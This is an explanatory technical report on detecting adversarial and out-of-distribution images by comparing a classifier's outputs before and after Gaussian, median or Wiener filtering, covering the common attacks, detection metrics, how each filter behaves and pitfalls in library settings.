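# Smoothing filters for detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution images

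## What smoothing-based detection does and the terms it uses

Smoothing-based detection checks the input to an image classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. The classifier processes the image twice, once as it arrived and once after a filter has smoothed it by giving each pixel a new value computed from the pixels around it. If the two outputs differ by much, the system raises an alarm. The usual filters (Gaussian, median and Wiener) are standard tools for removing noise from images. The method does not modify or retrain the classifier. At run time, it adds the filtering and one extra classification per filter.

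A photograph in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows the steps. The paper used YOLO, an object detector, which locates objects in a picture and gives a confidence for each. The same logic applies to a classifier. YOLO's confidence was 0.98 on the original photograph of a person and 0 after an attack altered the pixels. A light Gaussian blur, over neighbourhoods of 3×3 pixels, brought it back to 0.97. Someone who receives only the altered photograph can't see the original score, but can see the jump from 0 to 0.97, which is suspicious after such a slight blur. Confidence on untampered photographs changes little by comparison, and the three in the test set still averaged 0.969 after the same blur. The paper used the blur only to neutralise the attack, whereas a detector would also compare the scores before and after blurring.

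### Outputs, clean images and abnormal images

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

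A classifier's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether something is wrong with an image. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured a classifier's mean confidence at about 75% on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. On images altered by one common attack, its mean confidence was 99.7%.

A clean image is an unaltered image of the kind the classifier was built for. An adversarial image is a clean image that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the same thing. The perturbation is the difference between the two versions. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

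An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different source than the training data or shows a different kind of thing. It need not have been tampered with. A photograph of a zebra is OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, which will still spread its probability over the ten digits because it has no other classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether one can predict that a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that work with coining "out-of-distribution detection".

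### How attacks limit and find a perturbation

Attacks differ in how they limit changes to an image. An L-infinity attack can alter every pixel, but by no more than a limit called the perturbation size, or epsilon, which is usually given as a fraction of the full pixel range. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) gives 2/255 and 8/255 as common values, or 2 and 8 steps on the 255-step scale of an 8-bit image. An L2 attack limits the square root of the summed squared changes, which can stay low when many pixels change slightly. An L0 attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

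The changes a filter acts on differ considerably between attacks. In the ImageNet tests by Xu and colleagues, one L-infinity attack altered about 98% of the pixels by at most about 0.4% of the pixel-value range, which leaves a faint texture over the whole picture. An L0 attack altered about 0.3% of the pixels, some of them by 90% of the range, which leaves scattered bright and dark specks.

The simplest of the named attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that increases the error. FGSM moves every pixel by epsilon in that direction, in one step:

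x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(g(x), y))

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, g(x) the classifier's output and J the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of the same kind and clips the image after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than epsilon. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM started from a random point within the permitted range.

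The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces the wrong label. It minimises the size of the perturbation together with a penalty that stays positive until the logit of the wrong class exceeds all the others. There are versions for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. An attacker can also require a margin between the logits, which makes the error more confident but the perturbation larger. The search is slow. In the same ImageNet tests, FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image, while the L0 version of CW took 10 to 16 minutes.

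Three other attacks appear often in the literature. L-BFGS, an early attack on deep networks named after the optimisation routine it uses, minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and the loss for a chosen wrong label. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks pixels by their influence on the output and makes large changes to a few of the most influential ones.

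All of these normally require full access to the classifier. Results also depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the filter. An informed attacker knows which filter and threshold the detector uses and can search for an image that gets the same wrong label before and after filtering.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives each image a score from 0, for no change after filtering, to 2, for a complete change. Five clean images score 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Four adversarial images score 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.9. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, three of the four adversarial images raise an alarm, so the detection rate is 75%. One of the five clean images also raises an alarm, so the false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.0 removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 50%.

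AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random clean one, and it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. The adversarial image scores higher in 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. However, this detector misses half the attacks at a threshold with no false alarms, so an AUROC is not a substitute for a detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

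Papers differ in which images they count as "positive", which matters when comparing their results. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts in-distribution images as positives and uses the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate as its headline measure. In this report's terms, that is the share of OOD images the detector misses when its false positive rate is 5%. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score's direction is also reversed.

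Some papers report recall, which is the detection rate, and precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on the proportion of test images that are adversarial. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate has 95% precision on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If only one image in a thousand is adversarial, the same detector raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 images, so its precision is below 2%.

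### Replacing the image and comparing the outputs

A filter can defend a classifier in two ways. One is replacement, which Kim and colleagues call input purification. The system discards the original image and uses the classifier's output on the filtered version as the answer. The other is comparison, in which the system keeps the classifier's output on the original image unless the output on the filtered version is sufficiently different.

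In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested replacement on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With a Gaussian blur of kernel size 11, a convolutional network's error on adversarial images fell from 100% to 43.8%, while its error on clean images rose from 0.9% to 4.0%. The blur is weak as a replacement because the error on adversarial images is still high and the extra errors on clean images occur even when there is no attack.

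Comparison requires less of the filter than replacement does, because filtering only has to change the label, not correct it. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that raises an alarm whenever the labels before and after filtering differ. In one test with FGSM at an epsilon of 2/255, the detector caught 860 adversarial images, but filtering did not restore the original label for 213 of them. A replacement defence would have given a wrong answer on all 213.

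Replacement also creates a new vulnerability, which Xu and colleagues describe for a different simplification, rounding every pixel to pure black or white. An attacker can set all pixels to either 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person sees plain grey, but rounding turns the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses, and the classifier then labels that picture. Comparing the classifier's outputs on the grey and rounded images reveals the attack, because the two outputs are largely unrelated.

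Comparing the classifier's outputs on the original and filtered images measures whether the output is stable, not whether it is correct. A clean image that the classifier mislabels the same way both times raises no alarm, and neither does an adversarial image whose perturbation survives the filter. An alarm also does not reveal the correct label, so the operator needs a fallback. Xu and colleagues suggest alerting the user, taking a fail-safe action such as sending a drone back to base, or excluding a client who keeps submitting such images.

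### The two conditions

Xu and colleagues require the filter to undo the perturbation's effect when an image is adversarial and to barely change the classifier's output when an image is clean. The detector misses attacks if the first condition fails and raises false alarms if the second does.

There are reasons to expect both to hold at least roughly. Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker must keep the perturbation small to stay unnoticed, so it carries less information than the image and tolerates noise reduction less well. Classifiers can handle a fair amount of ordinary distortion. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "zebra" with 99.97% confidence and kept the label after the photograph was blurred. Gu and Rigazio inferred from their blurring results that adversarial noise is mostly in high frequencies, meaning differences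 between one pixel and the next, which smoothing removes. However, their observation concerns particular attacks, and attackers don't have to use fine-grained perturbations.

Simply disturbing the image is not enough. When *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* added random Gaussian noise to the attacked test photographs, YOLO's mean confidence reached only 0.153, against 0.937 after the blur. (The similarly named "randomized smoothing", as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it, pools a classifier's predictions over many copies of an image with added random noise and involves no blurring.)

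The conditions also conflict, because filter strength, the setting that controls how much a filter smooths, affects both the perturbation and the picture. For the convolutional network in Gu and Rigazio's tests, increasing the kernel size from 5 to 11 lowered the error on adversarial images from 53.8% to 43.8% but raised the error on clean images from 1.2% to 4.0%. Past some point, a stronger filter destroys the digit along with the perturbation. For one of Gu and Rigazio's simpler networks, without convolutions, the same change raised the error on adversarial images from 43.5% to 62.8% and on clean images from 2.6% to 11.3%.

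This reasoning does not apply to OOD images, because they contain no perturbation and so there is no earlier, correct output for the filter to restore. Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after smoothing can detect them only if smoothing changes the output more for OOD images than for clean ones, which is a separate assumption that needs its own evidence.

### Where the method came from

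Two years after Gu and Rigazio's 2014 blurring experiments, Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, got a more striking result on ImageNet photographs with an even simpler filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood. On images altered with L-BFGS, the filter raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the classifier's five most probable) from almost 0% to 73.0%, against 86.5% for the untampered originals. A larger 5×5 average did worse, at 68.0%. They attributed the recovery to the attack's upward and downward changes cancelling out within a small neighbourhood.

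Li and Li's detector was a separate classifier that used statistics from the network's internal layers. They applied the averaging filter only afterwards, to recover a usable label from each flagged image.

In 2017, researchers moved from recovery to detection. Xu and colleagues compared the full probability outputs before and after simplifying the image, and flagged the image when the difference passed a threshold. They called the method feature squeezing. Liang and colleagues compared only the labels, and chose how strongly to simplify each image based on its entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. Xu and colleagues also point to independent work by Meng and Chen, who made the same kind of comparison with a trained neural network instead of a fixed filter. Detectors of this kind are called prediction-inconsistency detectors.

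The idea is still in use. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) lists feature squeezing among the best-established ways of detecting adversarial images, but notes that filter-based methods apply only to image classifiers and that attackers can design around them. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tried the comparison with a 3×3 median filter on networks that recognise deepfakes and found that how well it worked depended heavily on the network.

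## How Gaussian, median and Wiener filters change an image

Gaussian, median and Wiener filters all smooth an image, but they remove different things. Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard pattern to a plain grey area by brightening and darkening alternate pixels by 2 steps on the 0–255 scale. A light Gaussian blur erases the pattern, while a 3×3 median filter leaves it unchanged. If the grey area instead contains a single white pixel, the median filter removes it, while the Gaussian only spreads it out. The choice of filter therefore limits which attacks a detector can catch.

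### The Gaussian filter

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / (2σ²)) / (2πσ²)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, in pixels, and the standard deviation σ (sigma) is the filter strength. Software evaluates the curve at whole-pixel distances and cuts it off at some radius. It then rescales the grid of weights, called the kernel, so that they add up to 1, which keeps the brightness of uniform areas unchanged. At σ = 1, the centre pixel gets about 16% of the weight, each of its four nearest neighbours about 10% and each diagonal neighbour about 6%.

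The effect on a pattern depends on how coarse the pattern is. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a frequency in cycles per pixel. A wave at 0.1 cycles per pixel repeats every ten pixels. The finest possible wave, at 0.5, alternates from one pixel to the next. A Gaussian filter multiplies the height of each wave by

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

For a wave that runs diagonally, f² is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical frequencies. A Gaussian filter with σ = 1 keeps exp(−0.197), or 82%, of a wave's height at 0.1 cycles per pixel, 29% at 0.25 and 0.7% at 0.5.

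The formula describes the continuous curve. A kernel sampled at whole pixels differs slightly from it, passing 1.4% of a wave at 0.5 cycles per pixel. Truncating the kernel changes the filter more. A 3×3 kernel with σ = 1 passes about 90% of a wave at 0.1 cycles per pixel. At 0.5 cycles per pixel, it passes about 10% and swaps light and dark. Two programs using σ = 1 may therefore apply noticeably different filters.

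Random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has equal power at all frequencies on average. A Gaussian blur reduces its standard deviation to 1/(2σ√π) of the original, which is 28% at σ = 1. Random changes of ±8 steps then shrink to a typical size of 2.3 steps. Raising σ to 2 lowers the remaining noise to 14%, but it also reduces a wave at 0.1 cycles per pixel to 45% of its original height, and such a wave may well be part of the picture.

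### Why some perturbations survive a blur

An adversarial perturbation does not have to look like random noise, and its pattern affects how much of it a blur removes. An L-infinity limit of 2/255 allows any perturbation that changes every pixel of a flat region by exactly 2 steps. If the changes alternate like a checkerboard, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 leaves about 0.02% of the pattern. If their signs are random, the same blur reduces the typical change to 0.56 steps. If the attack brightens a whole 20×20 block, the block's interior stays 2 steps too bright, because the blur averages pixels that have all changed by the same amount. Only a blur wide enough to smear objects of that size would remove this change.

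FGSM takes its signs from the loss gradient, so the coarseness of the pattern depends on the classifier and the image, not on epsilon.

Some evidence suggests that Gu and Rigazio's inference about high frequencies fails for some networks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) borrowed a technique for finding hidden messages in images. Their detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, giving the nearest four a weight of 1/2 and the diagonal four a weight of −1/4, and flags images whose average prediction error is too large. On MNIST digits altered by PGD at an epsilon of 0.2, it detected every attack on an ordinarily trained network, but under 1% of attacks on a network retrained with adversarial images.

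Schöttle and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks on the retrained network changing neighbouring pixels more uniformly, which kept each pixel close to its predicted value. This explanation is tentative, because it comes from initial tests whose details they omit for lack of space. If it holds generally, making a classifier more robust leaves less for a smoothing filter to remove.

In *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020) attacked two networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and averaged the spectra of the perturbations over 2,975 images. For one network, ICNet, the perturbation spectrum had a regular grid of peaks that was absent from clean images. Changing the attack strength or the number of iterations made little difference to the grid. A Gaussian filter suppresses peaks at high frequencies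 and passes peaks at low frequencies, however prominent they are.

### The median filter

A median filter slides a window over the image, sorts the pixel values inside it and replaces the centre pixel with the middle value. The window size sets the filter strength. In a 3×3 window, the output is the fifth of the nine sorted values.

If eight pixels in a 3×3 patch are 100 and the centre is 255, the median is 100, so a median filter removes the bright speck. A plain average changes the centre to 1,055/9, or about 117. A Gaussian filter with σ = 1 changes it to about 132 if the kernel covers only the patch. If the kernel is wider and the pixels beyond the patch are also 100, the centre becomes about 125 and its four nearest neighbours rise to about 115. The Gaussian filter spreads the speck's extra brightness over the surrounding pixels without reducing the total.

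The median stays at 100 with up to four white pixels among the nine, since the fifth value in order is still 100. With five, it becomes 255. If some altered pixels are black and others white, they fall at opposite ends of the sorted list, so the median can still be 100 with more than four altered pixels.

Median filtering is suited to countering L0 attacks such as JSMA. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10's 32×32 colour images, JSMA altered 8% to 10% of the pixels, or just under one per 3×3 window on average. If 10% of the pixels were altered at random positions, only about one window in 1,100 would contain five or more of them. But an attack does not choose positions at random, and influential pixels may cluster on the object.

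A median filter can fail to reduce small changes made to every pixel. On a flat area of 100s, a perturbation of plus or minus 2 leaves only the values 98 and 102. The median of nine such values is whichever is more common, so every output pixel is still wrong by 2 steps. A 3×3 average would shrink random errors of this kind to about 0.67 steps.

The checkerboard is an extreme case because a 3×3 median leaves it unchanged. The window around any pixel contains five pixels of that pixel's own shade (the centre and the four diagonals) and four of the other, so the median is always the existing value. The 3×3 median works better on noise with a bell-shaped distribution, where values near zero are common, and reduces the standard deviation to about 41% of its original value. A plain 3×3 average reduces it further, to 33%, and a Gaussian with σ = 1 reduces it to 28%.

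Gao (2020), in *Improved Detection of Adversarial Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, likewise argues that FGSM and BIM modify all the pixels, so noise remains after a median filter. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet results only partly support this. A 2×2 median filter restored the correct label on 85% of images from the L0 version of the CW attack, but on just 22% of FGSM images and 28% of BIM images. Yet it also restored the label on 75% to 81% of images from the L-infinity version of CW, which had altered at least 85% of the pixels. This is probably because CW's minimal changes leave an image barely past the class boundary, so a filter can restore the label without removing all the noise.

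#### Edges, lines and even-sized windows

A median filter preserves straight edges in an image better than a Gaussian does. Suppose the left half of an image has pixel value 50 and the right half 200. For a pixel next to the boundary, six of the nine values in a 3×3 window come from its own side, so the median leaves the edge unchanged. A Gaussian with σ = 1 turns the jump into a ramp of roughly 50, 59, 95, 155, 191 and 200.

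A 3×3 median filter deletes a line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels in the window. A Gaussian with σ = 1 keeps the line but reduces its contrast to 40%. The median also removes the corner pixels of a square, because only four of the nine values in the window around each corner belong to the square. A 5×5 median deletes lines up to two pixels wide, which can be whole pen strokes in a 28×28 image of a digit.

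A window with an even number of pixels has no single middle value and no centre. Xu and colleagues used a 2×2 window, treated the lower-right pixel as the centre, and took the greater of the two middle values, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Taking the greater value matches the median filter in SciPy, the Python scientific computing library they used, which always returns the item at position n // 2 of the sorted list, counting from zero, where n is the number of pixels in the window. For four pixels, this is the third-smallest value.

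Under this rule, a 2×2 window can discard two dark outliers but only one bright one. The output also shifts by half a pixel towards the lower right, because the window extends only up and to the left. The checkerboard of 98s and 102s, which a 3×3 median leaves unchanged, becomes a uniform 102 because every 2×2 window contains two of each value and the filter takes the larger. This removes the pattern but leaves the area 2 steps brighter than the clean image.

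### The Wiener filter by frequency

The Gaussian and median filters need no estimate of the noise. A Wiener filter does, and uses it to decide how much to smooth. In its original form it works separately on each frequency. Let x be the clean image's component at some frequency and n the noise there, so the received component is y = x + n. The filter multiplies y by a gain G, and the best gain is the one that makes the expected squared error as small as possible:

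E|x − Gy|² = (1 − G)²S + G²N

S is the average power (squared size) of the clean image at this frequency, and N is the average power of the noise. The term (1 − G)²S measures the image detail that the filter loses, and G²N the noise that it lets through. There is no term for the product of x and n, because the derivation assumes that the noise has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with the image. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives −2(1 − G)S + 2GN = 0, and therefore

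G = S / (S + N)

The Wiener filter's gain is 0.99 at frequencies where the image has 99 times the power of the noise, 0.5 where the two are equal, and 0.1 where the noise has nine times the power of the image. Photographs usually have most of their power at low frequencies, so the filter acts much like a blur when the noise is equally strong at every frequency. When the noise is concentrated at a few frequencies, the filter can reduce those and leave the others mostly unchanged, which a Gaussian filter cannot do.

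S and N are unknown for a new image, so Kapoor and colleagues estimated the gains in advance from pairs of clean and attacked training images. The attacks produce a grid of peaks that barely changes from image to image, so the same gains can be used on new images, at least for attacks on the network used to make the training pairs. They also found that the grid depends strongly on the network's architecture, so there is little reason to expect one set of gains to suit a different classifier.

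### Why a constant noise-to-signal ratio does not smooth

Image-processing textbooks usually present the Wiener filter as a way to undo blurring as well as noise. Gao gives it in this form:

x̂ = [H* / (|H|² + K)] · y

H is the frequency response of the blur assumed to have degraded the image, H* is its complex conjugate, and x̂ is the estimate of the clean component. K is a constant. The full formula, as NV5 Geospatial's *WIENER_FILTER* describes it, instead uses the noise power spectrum divided by the power spectrum of the undegraded image, which varies with frequency.

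An adversarial image has not been blurred, so H is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 + K) at every frequency. The filter therefore only dims the image. With K = 0.1, a pixel value of 200 becomes 182 and a perturbation of 2 becomes 1.8. The filter does not mix neighbouring pixels, and the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. If the classifier's output changes, the cause is the loss of brightness.

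Giving the Wiener filter a blur that never happened can amplify the attacker's perturbation. At a frequency where H = 0.3 and K = 0.01, the gain is 0.3/(0.09 + 0.01) = 3, so the filter triples the perturbation there. Gao does not report the H or K used in the experiments, and the formula alone does not establish how much the filter smoothed the images, if at all. To smooth an image that was not blurred, a Wiener filter needs a noise-to-signal ratio that varies with frequency or from place to place in the image.

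### The local Wiener filter

Most image libraries offer a version that varies from place to place. For each pixel p, it computes the mean m and the variance v of the surrounding window, takes a noise variance n, and outputs

m + [max(v − n, 0) / v] · (p − m)

This is the same gain as before, applied to a pixel's deviation from its local mean. If the noise is independent of the image, the measured variance v is the image's variance plus the noise variance n. The image's variance is therefore v − n, and S/(S + N) becomes (v − n)/v.

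The Wiener filter smooths flat areas such as sky much more than busy areas such as fur. Suppose the noise variance is 25, a standard deviation of 5 steps. In a nearly flat patch with a variance of 30, the gain is 5/30, or 0.17, so a pixel 10 steps above its local mean ends up 1.7 steps above it. In a busy patch with a variance of 900, the gain is 875/900, or 0.97, so the same pixel stays 9.7 steps above the mean.

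The max sets the gain to zero in patches whose measured variance is below the noise setting, so the output there is the local mean. The documentation for MathWorks' *wiener2*, a widely used Matlab function, gives the formula without the max. Anyone who implements the formula from the documentation has to add it, because otherwise a variance of 10 with a noise setting of 25 would give a gain of −1.5 and invert the local contrast.

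A perturbation of plus or minus epsilon at every pixel has a variance of epsilon squared if its signs balance, so a natural noise setting for an epsilon of 2 steps is 4. If a patch of sky has a variance of 1 before the perturbation, the measured variance is about 5 and the Wiener filter's gain is about 0.2. With a 3×3 window, the filter then shrinks random changes of 2 steps to about 0.8 steps. In fur with a variance of 900, the gain is above 0.99 and the perturbation remains almost unchanged.

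The same behaviour preserves isolated specks. In the patch of eight 100s around a 255, the mean is 117 and the variance is 2,373. With a noise setting of 25, the gain is 0.99 and the output is 254, whereas the median filter returns 100. The Wiener filter identifies detail only by high variance, and a single tampered pixel is enough to produce it.

A variance measured from nine noisy pixels is typically off by nearly half its value, so the gain of a 3×3 filter varies erratically from pixel to pixel and leaves blotches in areas that should be smooth. A larger window gives steadier estimates but includes more distant edges. PTC's *Example Wiener Filtering* applies a 7×7 window to a noisy picture of a square. The outline stays sharp, but noise remains in a band around it as wide as the window.

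#### The default noise estimate

If the user gives no noise variance, Matlab's Wiener filter uses the average of all the local variances in the image. SciPy's version follows Matlab's and does the same. This default is risky for a detector because the average includes variance from the image's own texture.

Suppose 60% of the patches in a clean photograph are flat, with a variance of 4, and 40% are textured, with a variance of 900. The filter uses the average variance, about 362, as its noise estimate. It then flattens the smooth areas completely and multiplies the texture by (900 − 362)/900, or 0.6, although the image contains no noise worth removing. An attack with an epsilon of 2 steps would raise the estimate only to 366. The strength of the default filter thus depends almost entirely on the content of the photograph rather than on the perturbation.

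Aja-Fernandez (2024), in *2-D adaptive noise-removal filtering*, provides a modified function with other ways to estimate the noise variance and recommends the mode, the most common local variance. In the example, the mode is 4, and using it preserves over 99% of the texture's contrast. For detection, a noise variance fixed in advance is even simpler and applies the same standard to every image.

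### When the perturbation is not noise

MathWorks recommends its Wiener filter for noise that has constant power and is "white", meaning equally strong at all frequencies. The filter's derivation also assumes that the noise is uncorrelated with the image. An adversarial perturbation can violate each of these conditions, and the consequences depend on which one it violates.

If the perturbation is correlated with the image, the cross term in the derivation can no longer be dropped. Let C be the average product of the image and the perturbation at some frequency. The best gain is then (S + C)/(S + N + 2C) instead of S/(S + N). Suppose an attack halves the height of one of the image's waves. The perturbation is minus half the wave, so its power is a quarter of the image's at that frequency. The correct gain is 2, but the standard formula gives 1/1.25 = 0.8, which reduces the wave further, to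 40% of its original height. Here the filter moves the image further from the clean version, in the direction the attacker wanted.

Kapoor and colleagues assume that the perturbation and the image have zero correlation. They justify this by transferability, meaning that a perturbation made for one network often fools others. This is weak support, since a perturbation that fools several networks can still correlate strongly with the image. Their averaged spectra are better evidence that the size of the perturbation at each frequency is predictable. However, the spectra don't show how the perturbation's waves line up with the image's, and C depends on that alignment.

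The local filter does not remove a perturbation whose local mean is not zero. If an attack brightens a 20×20 block by 2 steps, the local mean inside the block rises by 2 while the variance stays the same, so the filter pulls pixels towards the shifted mean.

The power of a perturbation can also vary across the image. Liang and colleagues showed that FGSM still fooled GoogLeNet when it changed only the 30,000 input values with the largest gradients, about 20% of the total. With the same epsilon, the average noise variance falls to about a fifth of epsilon squared, but it can still reach epsilon squared in the regions that matter, so a filter set to the average smooths those regions too little. From this result and the differences between attacks, Liang and colleagues concluded that a defender cannot assume any particular noise distribution. They avoided filters that rely on prior knowledge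 of the noise, and instead rounded pixel values and applied simple smoothing.

Gao argues that the Wiener filter should beat the median because minimising squared error brings the image closer to the clean one. But the filter is guaranteed to minimise squared error only under the assumptions above, and a small squared error does not ensure the right label. The filter may still be useful to a detector, which needs only a change in the classifier's output. Without that guarantee, the local Wiener filter mainly smooths flat areas, and only tests on real attacks can establish whether that is enough.

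### Colour channels, borders and library settings

The formulas above apply to a single grid of numbers, but a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Each channel is usually filtered separately. OpenCV's *Image Filtering* documentation specifies this for the computer-vision library's Gaussian and median functions. Taking the median of each channel separately can produce a colour that no pixel in the window had. For example, if a window consists of equal numbers of pure red, pure green and pure blue pixels, two-thirds of the values in each channel are zero, so the output is black.

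By default, SciPy's filter functions run along every axis of an array, including the colour channels. On a colour image, a median filter of size 3 therefore uses a 3×3×3 window that mixes red, green and blue values. It turns a leaf-green area with the values (60, 140, 50) into a dull grey (60, 60, 50), because the new green value is the median of all three channels. The Gaussian filter also mixes the channels, and with σ = 1 it turns pure red into a brownish (163, 76, 16). A classifier would probably react to such colour shifts on clean images too.

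The `axes` argument prevents this. For an array ordered height, width, colour, it should be (0, 1). If several images are stacked in one array, an unrestricted filter also blends neighbouring images.

Local Wiener functions vary in how they handle colour. MathWorks' version accepts only greyscale images. The free equivalent, Octave Forge's *wiener2*, accepts colour images but uses a 3×3×3 window for them by default, and its documentation suggests that 3×3 may be more useful. Gao converted the images to greyscale. If a detector compares a colour original with a grey filtered copy, the missing colour causes part of any change in the classifier's output, so the original should be converted to greyscale too. Kapoor and colleagues handled all three channels at once by extending the frequency transform across them.

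Where the filter window extends past the edge of the image, the software has to fill in the missing pixels. Xu and colleagues did this by mirroring the image. The choice of padding matters most for small images, because a 3×3 window reaches past the edge for 12% of the pixels in a 32×32 image but for under 2% in a 224×224 one. Padding with zeros is the worst option for a median filter. In a corner, five of the nine pixels in the window lie outside the image, so the corner pixel always turns black. SciPy's `medfilt2d`, which its documentation suggests as a faster median function for ordinary images, pads only with zeros.

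| Function | Strength settings and defaults | Border | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy `gaussian_filter` | σ required; kernel cut off at 4σ, so 9×9 at σ = 1 | Mirrors the image | Mixes channels unless restricted |
| OpenCV `GaussianBlur` | Odd kernel size; if σ is zero, computes it from the size | User's choice | Separate channels |
| SciPy `median_filter` | Window size required; even sizes allowed | Mirrors the image | Mixes channels unless restricted |
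| OpenCV `medianBlur` | Odd window size of at least 3 | Repeats the edge pixel | Separate channels |
| SciPy `wiener` | Odd window size; noise defaults to the average local variance | Not documented | A single size applies to every axis |
| MathWorks `wiener2` | Noise defaults to the average local variance | Not documented | Greyscale only |

When σ is not specified, OpenCV calculates it from the kernel size as 0.3 × ((size − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8. This gives 0.8 for a 3×3 kernel, 1.1 for 5×5 and 2.0 for 11×11. A paper that reports a kernel size without σ therefore doesn't fully specify its filter unless it also names the software and its defaults. OpenCV recommends setting both the size and σ, in case the rule changes.

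Number formats can also alter the result. SciPy blurs along one axis at a time and stores the intermediate result in the same format as the output. With 8-bit integers, this rounds values to whole steps partway through, which is coarse when the perturbation is only 1 or 2 steps. Converting the image to floating-point numbers first avoids the problem. OpenCV's median filter accepts floating-point images only for 3×3 and 5×5 windows, and larger windows require 8-bit input.

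The noise variance given to the Wiener filter must match the pixel scale. A variance of 25 on the 0–255 scale is 25/255², or about 0.0004, on the 0–1 scale. Entering 25 for an image on the 0–1 scale sets the gain to zero everywhere, so the filter becomes a plain average, with no error message.

Xu and colleagues also used non-local means, which replaces a small patch with the average of similar patches from a wider area. This reduces noise while preserving repeated structure. The defaults in OpenCV's *Denoising* are 7×7 patches, a 21×21 search area and a strength of 3, and the method is meant for white Gaussian noise.

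### Which filter removes what

The Wiener filter has two rows below because its frequency and local forms fail on different perturbations.

| Filter | Perturbations it removes | Perturbations that survive | Image detail it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Fine patterns that alternate within a few pixels; independent pixel noise | Slow waves and uniformly shifted blocks; large specks, as faint blobs | Fine texture and sharp edges |
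| Median | Large changes to fewer than half the pixels in a window | Small changes to every pixel; clusters that fill most of a window | Thin lines, small dots and corners |
| Wiener, by frequency | Changes at frequencies where the assumed noise outweighs the image | Changes at frequencies where the image is strong; changes that follow the image | Weak detail at the frequencies it suppresses, often fine texture |
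| Wiener, local | Small, fine-grained changes in flat areas | Changes in texture and near edges; isolated large specks; uniformly shifted blocks | Faint texture with a variance near or below the noise setting |

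## Scoring an image before and after filtering and setting the alarm threshold

The operator calibrates the detector once on clean images, then runs the same few operations on every image that arrives.

To calibrate the detector:

1. Choose one or more filters, and a score that measures how far the classifier's output moves.
2. Collect clean images that played no part in training the classifier.
3. Classify each image before and after filtering, and compute its score.
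4. Set the threshold so that only a small share of these scores, such as 5%, lie above it.

To check a new image:

5. Classify the image as received and keep the full output.
6. Apply each filter to a separate copy and classify the copies.
7. Compute a score for each filter. If there are several, keep the largest.
8. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, return the label from step 5.

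### Label change and L1 distance

The simplest score records only whether filtering changes the classifier's label. Liang and colleagues raise an alarm when C(x) ≠ C(T(x)), where C gives the label and T(x) is the filtered image. This works even with a classifier that returns only a label, and it needs no threshold. However, the only way to trade detections against false alarms is to change the filter. The rule also ignores how much the classifier's confidence changes. If a clean image is a near tie between two dog breeds, a slight blur can change the label and cause a false alarm. But if filtering an adversarial image lowers the classifier's confidence from 99% to 51%, the rule misses it because the label stays the same.

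Xu and colleagues use the L1 distance, which adds up the change in every class's probability:

score(x) = Σ |g_c(x) − g_c(x′)|, summed over all classes c

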